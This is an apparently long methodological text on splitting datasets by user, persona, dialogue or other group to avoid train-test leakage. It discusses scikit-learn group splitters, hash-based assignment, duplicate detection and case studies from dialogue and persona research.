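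Some datasets are released without the identifiers needed for useful grouping. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) splits each dataset at the highest level the release allows. One dataset contained separate frames from 16 videos but no video IDs, so it was split by frame, and a model trained on that dataset alone scored close to the maximum.

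Privacy is a common reason for missing user IDs. *WildChat* (2024) collected ChatGPT conversations without requiring accounts. Its release includes browser details and hashed internet addresses, which can help link a user's conversations, but some addresses changed even during a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats each hashed address as a user after removing 3,099 that probably belonged to shared networks, and warns that this is far less reliable than account logins. The filter does not detect when one person has several addresses, which is a bigger danger for splitting data than several people sharing one.

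Anonymous data can still be grouped. *IntTravel* (2026), a dataset of 163 million travel-app users, has shuffled and renumbered user IDs, but each person's rows still share a number. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting start-up funding, is stricter. Its maintainers grouped the rows by company before release, removed the company fields and kept the key to the anonymised IDs private. Outsiders can use the official split but have no company ID for building another.

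If no substitute is good enough, the claim has to be narrowed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) evaluates consumer complaints only as separate records because they have no stable user ID, but also tests at the user level on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which have one. Putting all unidentified rows in training is risky because some may come from people in the test set. *Dyship* (2026) did this with conversations that had no speaker-pair ID, but it used the Seamless Interaction splits, which already kept each participant in a single split.

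### One entity under several identifiers

IDs can also be wrong even when none are missing. *Seamless Interaction* reports rare cases of one person with two IDs and of two people with the same ID. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of translating maths problems into formal code, no problem ID appeared in both the training and test sets, but 34 problem statements appeared in both under different IDs, affecting 298 of the 950 test rows. This made little difference to the detection score, which was 0.961 on all test rows and 0.955 on the unaffected ones.

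Similarity search finds such cases by comparing the content of the rows. Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, used it on SoundDesc, which has 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound-effects archive. The task is to find the recording that matches a written description. They used audio fingerprinting, which looks for matching stretches of sound and so can detect excerpts and reprocessed copies as well as exact duplicates. After discarding weak matches, they had 3,601 pairs of matching recordings.

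To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers left the test set unchanged and removed 1,388 of the 23,085 training recordings, all of which had duplicates in the validation or test data. The share of descriptions for which the model ranked the right recording first fell from 31.3% to 26.6%. Removing the same number of recordings at random lowered it to between 29.8% and 30.2%, so the smaller training set explains only part of the drop. Among the 648 test recordings with duplicates, the share fell from 52.2% to 21.6%.

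Weck and Serra then built a new split that kept the duplicates. They made each matching pair a group and merged groups that shared a recording, which again gives connected components. With this split, the same model ranked the right recording first 27.3% of the time. When they also merged recordings with the same date, recordist and topic, the figure was 20.4%. They suggest that models may have relied on shared recording conditions. But the figure could also be lower because the stricter grouping puts more similar recordings together in the test set, so a description of a camel's call has more near-identical wrong answers.

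Whoever splits the data must judge how similar two rows have to be to count as one entity. *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) merges skin images that have the same lesion ID or the same perceptual hash, a code based on an image's appearance. It does not use a looser match for the split, because that would also link different lesions. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of fraudulent websites, drops test pages that are too similar to any training page instead of merging pages into groups. Sites built with the same kit may look alike, but the kit is usually unknown.

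Merging duplicates can bring back the giant group. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) grouped passages from six collections of instructions and similar texts by document, by identical or nearly identical wording, and by both. In Doc2Dial, a collection of government-service documents, the largest group had 1.6% of the passages when grouped by document, 1.3% by wording, and 98.8% by both. A single repeated passage links two whole documents, which average 65 passages each. In a collection of repair guides, the largest group grew from under 0.2% to 41.6%, while in the other four collections it stayed below 14%. Zheng and Xu already knew about the repair guides when they chose the six collections, so the sample does not show how common the problem is.

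Clustering similar rows can leave close pairs on opposite sides of the split, though it seems to offer smaller groups. Suppose four texts lie on a line at positions 0, 4, 6 and 10, and texts less than 5 apart count as related. If clusters form around the texts at 0 and 10, the text at 4 joins the first and the text at 6 joins the second, although they are only 2 apart. Fast clustering programs also take shortcuts. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, say that these can leave very similar protein sequences in different clusters.

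The program Refnd links pairs of rows that are within a chosen distance of each other and groups the rows into connected components. If a component is too large, Refnd can divide it into densely linked communities and then delete any training row that still has a link to a test row. The fast version of its search is approximate, so it can miss some close pairs.

Lavertu and colleagues tested Refnd on predicting the potency of antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They matched the sizes of the training sets and repeated each split ten times. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured potency.

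| Split | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clusters from MMseqs2, a standard program | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network was clearly better under the random split but slightly worse under Refnd's, so how researchers form groups can change which model they would choose.

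## Assigning whole groups to training, validation and test

### Random assignment

Once every row has a single group identifier, the simplest way to split the data is to shuffle the groups:

1. List the distinct group identifiers.
2. Put the list in random order and record the seed, the starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable.
3. Take the first 80% of the groups for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for the test.
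4. Send every row to the set its group is in.

Groups can also be defined by context, such as the prompt or question a text responds to. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, train models to predict which texts people prefer and split their data 80/10/10 by context, so all answers to one question go to the same set. If the accepted answer were in the training set and a rejected one in the test set, a model could reject the test answer simply because it disagrees with the accepted one.

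Scikit-learn's GroupShuffleSplit randomly assigns groups to two sets. To get three, one can run it twice, first taking 10% of the groups for the test set and then a ninth of the remaining groups for validation. According to the scikit-learn page *GroupShuffleSplit*, these proportions refer to groups, not rows, so the share of rows can differ. In the earlier dataset, 900 users wrote one message each and 100 users wrote fifty each. A random test set of 200 users has 20% of the messages on average, but the share depends on how many of the prolific users it includes. The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so 17% or 23% would not be unusual.

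According to the scikit-learn user guide, the library's better-known function, train_test_split, cannot take groups into account. Its "stratify" option keeps the proportion of each label the same in the training and test sets. Passing the user ID to this option spreads each user's rows across both sets, which is the opposite of a group-wise split.

### Largest group first

When group sizes differ a lot, a greedy algorithm can get closer to the intended number of rows. It makes the best choice at each step and never revises it.

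1. Set a target number of rows for each set.
2. Sort the groups from largest to smallest.
3. Put the next group in the set that is furthest below its target, counted in rows.
4. Repeat step 3 until no groups are left.

Suppose eight users wrote 100 messages, and the targets are 70 messages for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. If two sets are equally far below their targets, all of a user's messages go to the set listed first.

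| Messages by this user | Still missing in training | Still missing in validation | Still missing in test | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 15 | 15 | Training |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | 15 | Training |
| 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 | Training |
| 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 | Validation |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Test |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Test |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 | Training |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Validation |

The sets end up with 69, 15 and 16 messages. An exact 70/15/15 split is possible if the user with 15 messages goes to validation, the users with 12 and 3 go to test, and everybody else goes to training. But the validation score would then depend on one person, so it helps to set a minimum number of groups per set as well as a target number of rows.

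A more serious drawback is that the greedy algorithm tends to put the largest groups in training, because training has the largest target. In the example, the three most active users are all in training, so the test measures performance only on less active users. If active users write differently, the score will be biased. Rerunning the algorithm doesn't help, because it gives the same assignment every time. One remedy is to sort users into bands by activity and randomly assign the users in each band to the three sets.

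### Rotating the test set

K-fold cross-validation by group builds the k parts, or folds, from whole groups, so every group is in the test set exactly once. scikit-learn implements this as GroupKFold, which by default uses the greedy algorithm with equal targets, so the next-largest group always goes to the fold with the fewest rows. With the eight users above and three folds, the folds have 33, 33 and 34 messages.

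Since version 1.6, GroupKFold can also shuffle the groups. It then gives each fold about the same number of groups, whatever their size, so a fold with the three most active users would have 65 of the 100 messages. According to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* documentation, shuffled folds have about the same number of rows. According to the user guide, they have about the same number of groups, which is how the August 2026 source code works.

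LeaveOneGroupOut tests on one group at a time, which is the same as GroupKFold with as many folds as groups. Each model trains on almost all the data, but training one model per group takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of users. Some measures also can't be calculated for every group, such as AUC, which compares positive cases with negative ones and is therefore undefined for a user whose messages all have the same label.

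### Balancing the labels as well

If only a few users write abuse, a fold may contain hardly any abusive messages. StratifiedGroupKFold is designed to spread the labels evenly over the folds while keeping each group whole. It starts with the groups whose label counts are most uneven, typically large groups with mostly one label. It puts each group in the fold that gives the most even spread, measured by the standard deviation of each label's rows across the folds, averaged over the labels. If several folds are equally good, it picks the one with the fewest rows.

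This algorithm is also greedy, and the scikit-learn user guide warns that it may produce unbalanced folds even when perfect balance is possible. This happens in the guide's own example, which has six groups of three rows each, with 6 positive and 12 negative rows in total. The groups must be divided into three folds, called A, B and C here.

| Group | Positive rows | Negative rows | Fold chosen by the tool | Fold in a balanced solution |
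|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | C | C |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | A | C |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | B | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | C | B |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | A | A |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | B | B |

The tool's folds have 1, 2 and 3 positive rows, while the balanced solution has 2 in each. The algorithm assigns groups 5 and 6 first, then puts group 1 in fold C. The balanced solution needs group 2 in fold C as well, but the algorithm puts it in fold A because that makes the labels slightly more even at that step.

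It may also be impossible for any method to balance the folds. According to scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* documentation, the method gives results close to GroupKFold's when a few groups contain many of the rows. Shuffling only reorders groups whose label counts are equally uneven, so different seeds can give nearly the same folds.

When the tool does balance the labels, the folds are more alike than random folds would be, so the scores vary less from fold to fold. The user guide notes that when a label is rare, the spread in scores no longer reflects how uncertain the result is. It describes stratification as a solution to an engineering problem, such as undefined scores and failed training runs, rather than a statistical one.

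### Assignment by hash

Many datasets grow after the first split. A shuffle with the same seed gives the same order only if the list is the same, and adding one user can change every user's position. If the new order is unrelated to the old one, an 80/10/10 split moves about 80% of the old test users into training. This does no harm if the researchers retrain every model, but if they test an older model on the new test set, it will already have trained on about 80% of the test users who were in the dataset when it was trained.

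Assigning users by hash avoids the problem. An identifier's hash looks random but never changes. With the standard function SHA-256, one can take the first 32 binary digits of the hash as a whole number h and compute

u = h / 2³²,

which lies between 0 and 1. Identifiers with u below 0.1 go to the test, those from 0.1 up to 0.2 go to validation, and the rest go to training. No user's place depends on anybody else's, so new users cannot move old ones.

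The method works only if the cut-offs stay fixed and everyone writes the identifiers in the same way, since "User7" and "user7" have unrelated hashes. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable because, without a fixed seed, it gives different values for the same text each time the program starts. A new dialogue can also merge two groups by linking a test speaker to a training speaker, in which case the simplest solution is to leave that dialogue out.

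*OdysSim*, the collection of about 60 datasets for simulating people, uses hashing on a large scale. Its splitting program applies the formula above to a character's profile, the set of descriptive words that stands in for a persona ID. For each dataset, the program aims for a test set of 0.5% of the rows or 100 rows, whichever is larger, and divides this target by the number of rows to get the cut-off. The 47 datasets split by profile (46 according to a table in the same paper) supply 91.8% of the 128,045 test rows. The other 16 are split by row, so the paper's description of the whole training and test sets as "persona-disjoint" is too broad.

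Of the 6,281 distinct profiles in the test set, 115 also occur in training, so 98.2% of the test profiles are new, although the paper reports 99.98%. The paper attributes all 115 to the 16 datasets with a row-level split, but its table lists at most 18 profiles in those datasets. Most of the overlap must therefore come from the other 47 datasets, probably because their cut-offs differ. For example, a profile with a hash value of 0.02 goes to the test set in a dataset of 1,200 rows, where the cut-off is 0.083, but to training in a dataset of a million rows, where the cut-off is 0.005. Using one cut-off for all datasets that might share entities would prevent this.

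The rule also makes the splits of small datasets unstable. Below 20,000 rows, the target is always 100 rows, so the cut-off falls as the dataset grows. If a dataset went from 5,000 to 10,000 rows, its cut-off would drop from 2% to 1%, and about half of its test profiles would move to training. OdysSim publishes its cut-offs, and anyone who adds data should keep them.

Another weakness of hashing is that the set sizes are only approximate. The dataset humanual_book has 181 profiles and a cut-off of 0.5%, so the expected number of test profiles is 0.9, and the chance of getting none is 0.995^181, or about 40%. Its test set came out empty. The researchers instead took the 15 profiles with the lowest hashes, which gave 2,571 test rows, far more than the target of 173. They made the same kind of exception for two other datasets. Taking the lowest hashes makes the split less stable, because a new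 profile with a low hash can push an old one out of the lowest 15.

### Holding out users and articles together

If a model will face new users and new articles at the same time, the test needs rows in which both are new. Suppose the researchers hold out 20% of the users and, independently, 20% of the articles, and the rows are spread evenly over all combinations. The rows then divide as follows:

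| | Known articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Known users | 64%, for training | 16%, to test on new articles |
| New users | 16%, to test on new users | 4%, to test on both |

Only 64% of the rows are available for training, because every other row involves a held-out user, a held-out article or both. Holding out 10% of each raises the training share to 81% but leaves only 1% of the rows for testing where both the user and the article are new.

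Cross-validation can make the last test larger. If the users are split into five folds and the articles into five folds, there are 25 ways to choose one fold of each. Every row belongs to one of these combinations, so over 25 training runs, each row is tested exactly once, on a model trained on neither its user nor its article. Each run still trains on 64% of the rows.

Meiri, Shubi and colleagues (2025) report all three kinds of test in *Déjà Vu?*. The task was to tell from a recording of someone's eye movements whether they were reading an article for the first or second time. The recordings came from 180 people, who each read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. In each of ten splits, the test set had 54 combinations of participant and article: 18 with only the participant new, 18 with only the article new and 18 with both new.

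XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, correctly classified 69.5% and 70.7% of the recordings in the two tests with one new side, and 68.7% when both sides were new. Guessing gives 50%, and each score has a margin of about 2 points. On an easier task, in which the model was given both readings and had to put them in order, it scored 91.5%, 92.2% and 90.6%.

The scores are probably this close because of the experiment's design. Each combination of participant and article supplies one first reading and one second reading, so knowing the person or the article reveals nothing about the label. A "known" participant also had at most one other article in training, which provides little data for recognising that person. In data where some users are nearly always abusive and others never are, the tests could give very different results. Meiri and colleagues also did not test known participants with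 known articles, so their figures cannot show what scores a row-level split would have produced.

### Searching for the best assignment

Greedy algorithms and random draws can both miss a better split. Another approach is to write down what makes a split good and have a computer search for the best one. Let n_g be the number of rows in group g and T_s the target for set s, and let x_gs be 1 if group g goes to set s and 0 otherwise. The split closest to the targets is the one that minimises

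Σ_s | Σ_g n_g x_gs − T_s |,

provided that every group goes to exactly one set. One can add conditions, such as at least five groups per set, or further terms for the balance of labels. Meiri and colleagues, for example, required equal numbers of immediate and delayed rereadings in every part of the split.

Eight groups can be assigned to three sets in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, so a computer can try them all and would find the exact 70/15/15 split that the greedy algorithm missed. For 100 groups there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways, which is too many to try. Integer optimisation programs can often still solve such problems, because they rule out large numbers of assignments without trying each one.

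DataSAIL, a Python package for biological data that Roman Joeres, David Blumenthal and Olga Kalinina published in 2025, applies this approach to similarity as well as identity. It tries to split the data into sets of roughly the desired sizes, with as little similarity as possible between rows in different sets. Its developers proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The package therefore clusters similar items first and then uses integer optimisation to assign the clusters to sets. It can also split on two identifiers, such as a drug and the protein it acts on, but this requires dropping some of the pairs.

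DataSAIL reduces similarity between the sets but may not eliminate it, whereas the program Refnd can delete every training row that is too similar to a test row. DataSAIL is most useful where similarity is a matter of degree, as with proteins or near-duplicate texts. Two user IDs are either the same or different, so a split by user rarely needs more than the size formula above.

### Dominant groups and small numbers of groups

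No algorithm can balance the sets if one group is larger than the set it must fit into. With five folds, GroupKFold divides the eight users above into folds of 30, 20, 18, 16 and 16 messages, because the user with 30 messages fills a fold alone. The problem is worse in real collections such as a well-known hate-speech dataset that two users dominate.

If a user who wrote a large share of the messages is in the test set, the score mostly measures performance on that person. Putting the user in training avoids this, but the model may then learn that person's habits instead of the task. Capping the number of messages per user, for example at 50 chosen at random, reduces both problems but discards some data.

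If the dominant group has to stay in the test set at full size, one can compute a score for each group and average the scores. *OdysSim* does this with datasets as the groups. One dataset supplies 80,622 of the 128,045 test rows (63%) and would dominate an average over rows, so *OdysSim* computes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for each dataset and takes the geometric mean. This gives small datasets as much weight as large ones, so a few unusual rows in a small dataset can noticeably affect the result.

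Having few groups limits the choice of method. GroupKFold stops with an error if there are fewer groups than folds. GroupShuffleSplit still works, but its repeated test sets can overlap. With ten groups and two in each test set, there are only 45 possible test sets, and two random ones share at least one group 38% of the time, so ten repeats are far from ten independent tests. K-fold by group or leave-one-group-out makes better use of the data, because every group is in the test set exactly once.

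The score on a small test set depends on who is in it, so researchers comparing two models should test both on the same splits. That way, a difficult person affects both scores. They should also fix the seeds before they see any scores, so that they can't choose the split that makes their model look best.

### What has to wait until after the split

A group-wise split can still leak if some of the processing comes before it. A safe order is:

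1. Correct the identifiers, merge duplicates and form the groups.
2. Assign the groups to sets and save the assignment.
3. Cut texts into chunks or dialogues into windows, and put each piece in the same set as its group.
4. Oversample or augment the training rows only.
5. Work out vocabularies, scaling and other features from the training rows, then apply them to the other sets.
6. Choose the settings on the validation set.
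7. Score the chosen model on the test set.

Oversampling means repeating rows with a rare label so that the model sees more of them. If this is done before a row-level split, copies of the same row can end up on both sides. A group-wise split keeps the copies together, but repeated rows in the test set still change the label proportions and distort the score. Augmentation means creating altered versions of existing rows, for example by paraphrasing them. A paraphrase can keep the group identifier of its original, but some methods blend two rows into a new one. If the two rows come from different users, the new row contains data from both, so it cannot be safely assigned to either side of a split by user.

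Features can leak information from the test set even when no messages are copied between sets. Building the vocabulary from all the messages lets words that only test users write influence the model's inputs. The effect may be small for a vocabulary, but it can be large for a feature that uses the labels, such as the share of a user's messages that are abusive.

Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, follow this order in a study of authorship. Their models use the frequency and position of single characters to identify which of ten Romanian authors wrote a text. They group files by source text rather than by author, because the models can only identify authors who were in the training data. The collection has 400 files from 392 source texts, of which they assign 276 to training, 58 to validation and 58 to the test. When one of the models works on short windows of a text, the windows stay in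 the same set as the text. They use only the training data to choose which characters to count and how to scale the counts.

One version of their system has a second stage that reranks the five most likely authors from the first. The second-stage model trains only on predictions for texts that the first-stage models were not trained on. Predictions for their own training texts would be unusually accurate, so the second model would learn to rely too heavily on first-stage predictions. Any system that trains one model on another's output needs the same precaution, with the groups kept whole in both stages.

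Avram and Ţurcaş choose their settings by five-fold cross-validation on the training and validation texts, again with each source text in a single fold. Grouping matters here because a validation set containing users from the training set favours settings that help the model recognise people, such as longer training. If the test users are new, the final score will still be valid, but the researchers may have missed a better model. This mistake is easy to make in scikit-learn, where passing the number 5 to request five folds splits the data by row.

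*OdysSim* deliberately includes familiar profiles, ones also used in training, in its validation set. After removing the test rows, the researchers draw the validation rows at random from the training data and use them to choose which saved version of the model to keep. They also compare the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, with the test loss, and treat a growing gap as a sign that the model is memorising personas. This comparison is useful, but choosing a version by its results on familiar profiles can favour memorisation. Using one validation set of new profiles to choose the model and another of familiar profiles to measure the gap would avoid this problem.

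## Dialogue data: personas, speakers and overlapping windows

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) set aside 100 PERSONA-CHAT personas for validation and another 100 for testing before collecting any chats. Crowdworkers had written all 1,155 personas, each at least five short sentences long. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues, with 1,000 for validation and 968 for testing.

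If Zhang and colleagues had instead drawn both personas of each dialogue from the whole pool, only about 82 of the 10,907 dialogues would have had two test personas, since (100/1,155)² is 0.75%. Splitting the finished dialogues at random would have put almost every test persona in training too, since each persona appears in about 19 dialogues. A model could easily have recognised those personas, because Zhang and colleagues found the right persona with 94.3% accuracy by matching people's lines to persona descriptions by shared words.

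The split separates personas, but the paper doesn't describe dividing the crowdworkers who played them, so the same person may have written lines in both training and test dialogues. Test results therefore support claims about new personas but not about new writers.

People who play a character tend to repeat the wording of its description, so a model could find the right reply by looking for shared words. To try to prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also had other workers rewrite every persona. For example, liking basketball might become being a fan of Michael Jordan. The models then had to pick a speaker's real next line from 20 candidates, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

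| Model | No persona given | Original persona | Rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Profile memory network | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

The original descriptions nearly doubled the word-matching score, but the rewritten ones didn't improve it. The profile memory network, which learns which lines of the persona are relevant, still gained a little from the rewritten descriptions. No split could have removed this shortcut, because each test row contains both the persona and the reply.

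### Later divisions of persona data

*Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) reviews eighteen systems, nine of which used PERSONA-CHAT or ConvAI2, a contest version of PERSONA-CHAT with a new test set. It also describes two newer datasets, PersonaMinEdit and IT-ConvAI2, whose makers rewrote or filtered the rows so that the test set contains only unseen personas.

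Some studies made their own splits, and it isn't always clear what they kept together. In *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the ConvAI2 test set, which has 200 new personas. For validation, they took 800 dialogues from the training set "together with its profile texts". This could mean that they removed those personas from training, or only that each dialogue kept its persona description. If they picked the dialogues at random, nearly all the validation personas were also in training. The test score would still measure performance on new personas, but the researchers would have chosen their settings using personas the model had seen in training.

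*Regularizing Dialogue Generation by Imitating Implicit Scenarios* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) cuts dialogues into windows of seven turns. The first three turns are the history, the fourth is the reply to generate, and the last three are future turns that only a "teacher" model receives. The PERSONA-CHAT windows are divided into about 67,000 for training, 8,500 for validation and 8,000 for the test. The paper doesn't state whether all windows from one dialogue went to the same set. The sizes fit both the original split and a random 80/10/10 division, so they don't show which one the paper used.

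The difference could be large. If windows advance one turn at a time, a reply from the middle of a dialogue also appears in six other windows. If the windows are split randomly 80/10/10, the probability that at least one of those six is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁶, or 99.99%. The model would then have trained on a window containing the reply it is tested on, though as history or future context rather than as the answer.

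In *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used 5.44 million dialogues by 1.31 million people on the Chinese social network Weibo. They randomly drew 10,000 dialogues for validation and 10,000 for one of their two test sets, and don't mention separating speakers. With two speakers per dialogue, the average person appears in about eight dialogues, so many test speakers are probably also in the training data. The model receives each speaker's gender, location and interest tags, and an unusual combination of tags could identify someone almost as well as a user ID. The random test can show that replies fit the given profiles, but not that they would fit equally well for people outside the training data.

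### New personas, or new sessions with known people

Two projects from 2026 state their splits clearly but divide their data differently because they make different claims. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSIST, a benchmark for chatbots that keep track of a user's preferences. Each dialogue first establishes some preferences, then adds vague or passing remarks, and finally pressures the model to abandon what it has learned, for example by appealing to authority or urgency. The 9,600 dialogues come from 1,200 personas, and all eight dialogues of a persona are in the same set.

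The split is also meant to keep each persona's central preferences, and close paraphrases of them, out of the other sets. This would be difficult if many personas shared preferences, because each shared preference would link two personas into one group. Judging by the published figures, few seem to. The researchers built the personas from a bank of 9,760 statements, and each persona has 8.13 on average. The 1,200 personas therefore have about 9,756 statements in total, which is almost exactly the size of the bank, as one would expect if no statement were used twice.

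Results on PERSIST can therefore support claims about new personas. They are weaker evidence about new situations, because the same partly automated process produced the dialogues in every set, with the same six kinds of pressure. CORE, the system that Zhang, Li and colleagues evaluate, was not trained on PERSIST data, so its score did not depend on the split. The split matters for anyone who later trains on the 7,200 dialogues reserved for training.

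The same paper re-divides PERSONA-CHAT into 8,448 training, 1,024 calibration and 1,024 test dialogues, and describes these sets as disjoint by persona profile. This probably applies to only one of the two personas in each dialogue. The new test set is larger than either original held-out set, so it must include dialogues from both of those sets or from the original training set. Personas in the training set were paired at random with many others, so separating both speakers there would have meant discarding many dialogues, but the three new sets together contain 96% of the original number.

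*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a particular person will say next. It models eight known people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. Everyone in the test data is also in the training data, so the paper splits by session, which is one court hearing, one parliamentary question time, one podcast episode or one comment thread. It also keeps the test sessions out of the pool of past examples the model can look up.

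An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that examples from the same person improve predictions. Their Recon method writes explanations for a person's past remarks and keeps those from which a model can best reconstruct the remark. On the Supreme Court data, a language model chose Recon's predictions over those of a simpler method in 61.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the examples came from one person and the test from another, the figure fell to 49.0%. Zhu and colleagues want to measure this advantage, but it would be leakage in a test on new people.

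The researchers shuffled the sessions instead of ordering them by date, so their split supports claims about other sessions with these eight people, but not specifically about later ones. The Reddit sessions may also overlap. The researchers removed threads that were only the beginning of a longer one, but two branches of the same discussion could remain as separate sessions and share the opening post.

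### Dialogues that occur more than once

Splitting by dialogue or persona doesn't help if the dataset contains the same dialogue twice under different IDs. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, examined two popular collections, DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles. They measured the overlap between two utterances u and v as

R(u, v) = 2|u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|),

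where |u| is the number of words in u and |u ∩ v| is the number of words in common, regardless of order. "Nice to meet you" and "Nice to meet you too" have four words in common out of four and five, so R is 8/9, or 0.89.

Each row consists of a context and a reply. The overlap between two rows is the lower of their context overlap and their reply overlap, so two rows that both begin with "hello" don't count as duplicates if their replies have nothing in common. A test row's overlap with the training set is its highest overlap with any training row.

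By this measure, 23.15% of the DailyDialog test rows and 34.49% of the OpenSubtitles test rows were identical to a training row. Many others were nearly identical, such as a row that differed only by a speaker label in front of each line. The DailyDialog duplicates probably arose because the dialogues came from websites for English learners, which share teaching material. OpenSubtitles groups subtitles by the film's IMDb ID, but different versions of a film can have different IDs. For example, the Korean film *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake share much of their dialogue.

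Wen and colleagues trained the language model T5-small to write replies and scored them with BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the real one. On DailyDialog, the model scored about 34 on the full test set and about 8 on the test rows with an overlap of at most 0.80. On OpenSubtitles, it scored 15 and 3. In one case, the same exchange was in the training data, and the model greeted somebody by the right name although the name appeared nowhere in the context.

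With the duplicates in the test set, the OpenSubtitles score was still rising after 1,000 passes through the training data, because the model was still memorising. A published score can therefore depend on when the researchers stopped training. Wen and colleagues point to two earlier papers that reported BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on OpenSubtitles. Stopping time may not explain that whole difference, since OpenSubtitles has no standard split and the papers may have used different test sets.

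To repair the data, Wen and colleagues compared whole dialogues or films and removed the near-duplicates. They then divided what was left into three sets and cut it into rows. Finally, they deleted any remaining identical pairs of context and reply, which occur naturally in exchanges such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome".

On the cleaned data, some published improvements became doubtful. AdaLabel, a method for training a Transformer to give more varied replies, scored 6.72 on DailyDialog with a single turn of context, while an ordinary Transformer scored 7.33. On OpenSubtitles, AdaLabel scored higher, at 5.66 against 4.89.

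### The label of the neighbouring turn

Even without duplicates, a dialogue can leak if researchers cut it into overlapping windows before splitting the data. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that predict the next dialogue act, which is the function of a turn, such as asking a question or confirming a booking.

Suppose a model predicts the act of a dialogue turn from the five turns before it. One row contains turns 1 to 5 and is labeled with the act of turn 6. The next row contains turns 2 to 6 and is labeled with the act of turn 7. The rows share four turns, so if the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the model may predict the first row's label for the second because their inputs are similar.

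The copied label belongs to the neighbouring turn, so it can be right or wrong. It is right if turn 7 has the same act as turn 6, which Amini and colleagues call a continuation. It is wrong if the act changes, which they call a transition. Let c be the share of continuations, and let Δ_C and Δ_T be the average changes in score on continuations and transitions. The change in the total score is

Δ = cΔ_C + (1 − c)Δ_T.

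Copying makes Δ_C positive and Δ_T negative, so the total can rise, fall or stay the same. With few continuations, the total rises only if the gain on each continuation is much larger than the loss on each transition.

Amini and colleagues used three collections. SGD has dialogues between users and a booking assistant, written by crowdworkers from computer-generated outlines. In STAR, a person plays the assistant. AMI contains recorded meetings. All three have official splits by dialogue or meeting, so the researchers had to introduce leakage themselves.

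They held out some dialogues and randomly divided their rows into four parts. To test one part, they trained a classifier twice, first on other dialogues only, and then with some of those training rows replaced by the other three parts. They matched the labels, so both training sets had the same size and nearly the same mix of acts. Because the division was random, chance determined whether the second training set included the row just before a test row.

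They repeated this five times with new random parts. For each test row t, they subtracted the first version's score from the second's and fitted the difference D as

D = α_t + βL + δL′ + γN + ε,

where L is 1 if the preceding row was in training and 0 if it was not, L′ is the same for the following row, N is the number of other training rows from the same dialogue, α_t is a constant for each test row, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β estimates the effect of the preceding row alone. The table shows it for a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs, together with the results of an ordinary row-level split.

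| | SGD | STAR | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations | 13.5% | 9.9% | 23.2% |
| Effect of the preceding row on continuations | +0.0285 | +0.1286 | +0.2209 |
| Effect of the preceding row on transitions | −0.0129 | −0.0492 | −0.0722 |
| Row-level split compared with split by dialogue: continuations | +0.0175 | +0.1406 | +0.2256 |
| Row-level split compared with split by dialogue: transitions | −0.0148 | −0.0513 | −0.0147 |
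| Row-level split compared with split by dialogue: all rows | −0.0094 | −0.0312 | +0.0411 |

(The SGD score is a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The STAR and AMI scores are natural logarithms of the probability the classifier gives to the right act, so +0.2209 means a probability about 25% higher and −0.0722 means one about 7% lower.)

The row-level split helped continuations and hurt transitions in all three datasets, but it lowered the total on SGD and STAR and raised it on AMI. Under the equation, the total rises only if the gain on continuations is at least 6.4 times the loss on transitions on SGD, 9.1 times on STAR and 3.3 times on AMI. The actual ratios were about 1.2, 2.7 and 15. A lower score than a split by dialogue gives is therefore not evidence that a row-level split is free of leakage.

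Further tests traced the effect to the neighbouring label. An earlier row from the same dialogue that shared no turns with the test row had no detectable effect on continuations. Removing the rows on either side of the test row eliminated 84% to 93% of the gain on continuations, while removing the same number of other rows made almost no difference. Shuffling the labels within each dialogue eliminated the gain on SGD and AMI. About a quarter of it remained on STAR, where the assistant's standard phrases often meant that a shuffled row got the right label by chance.

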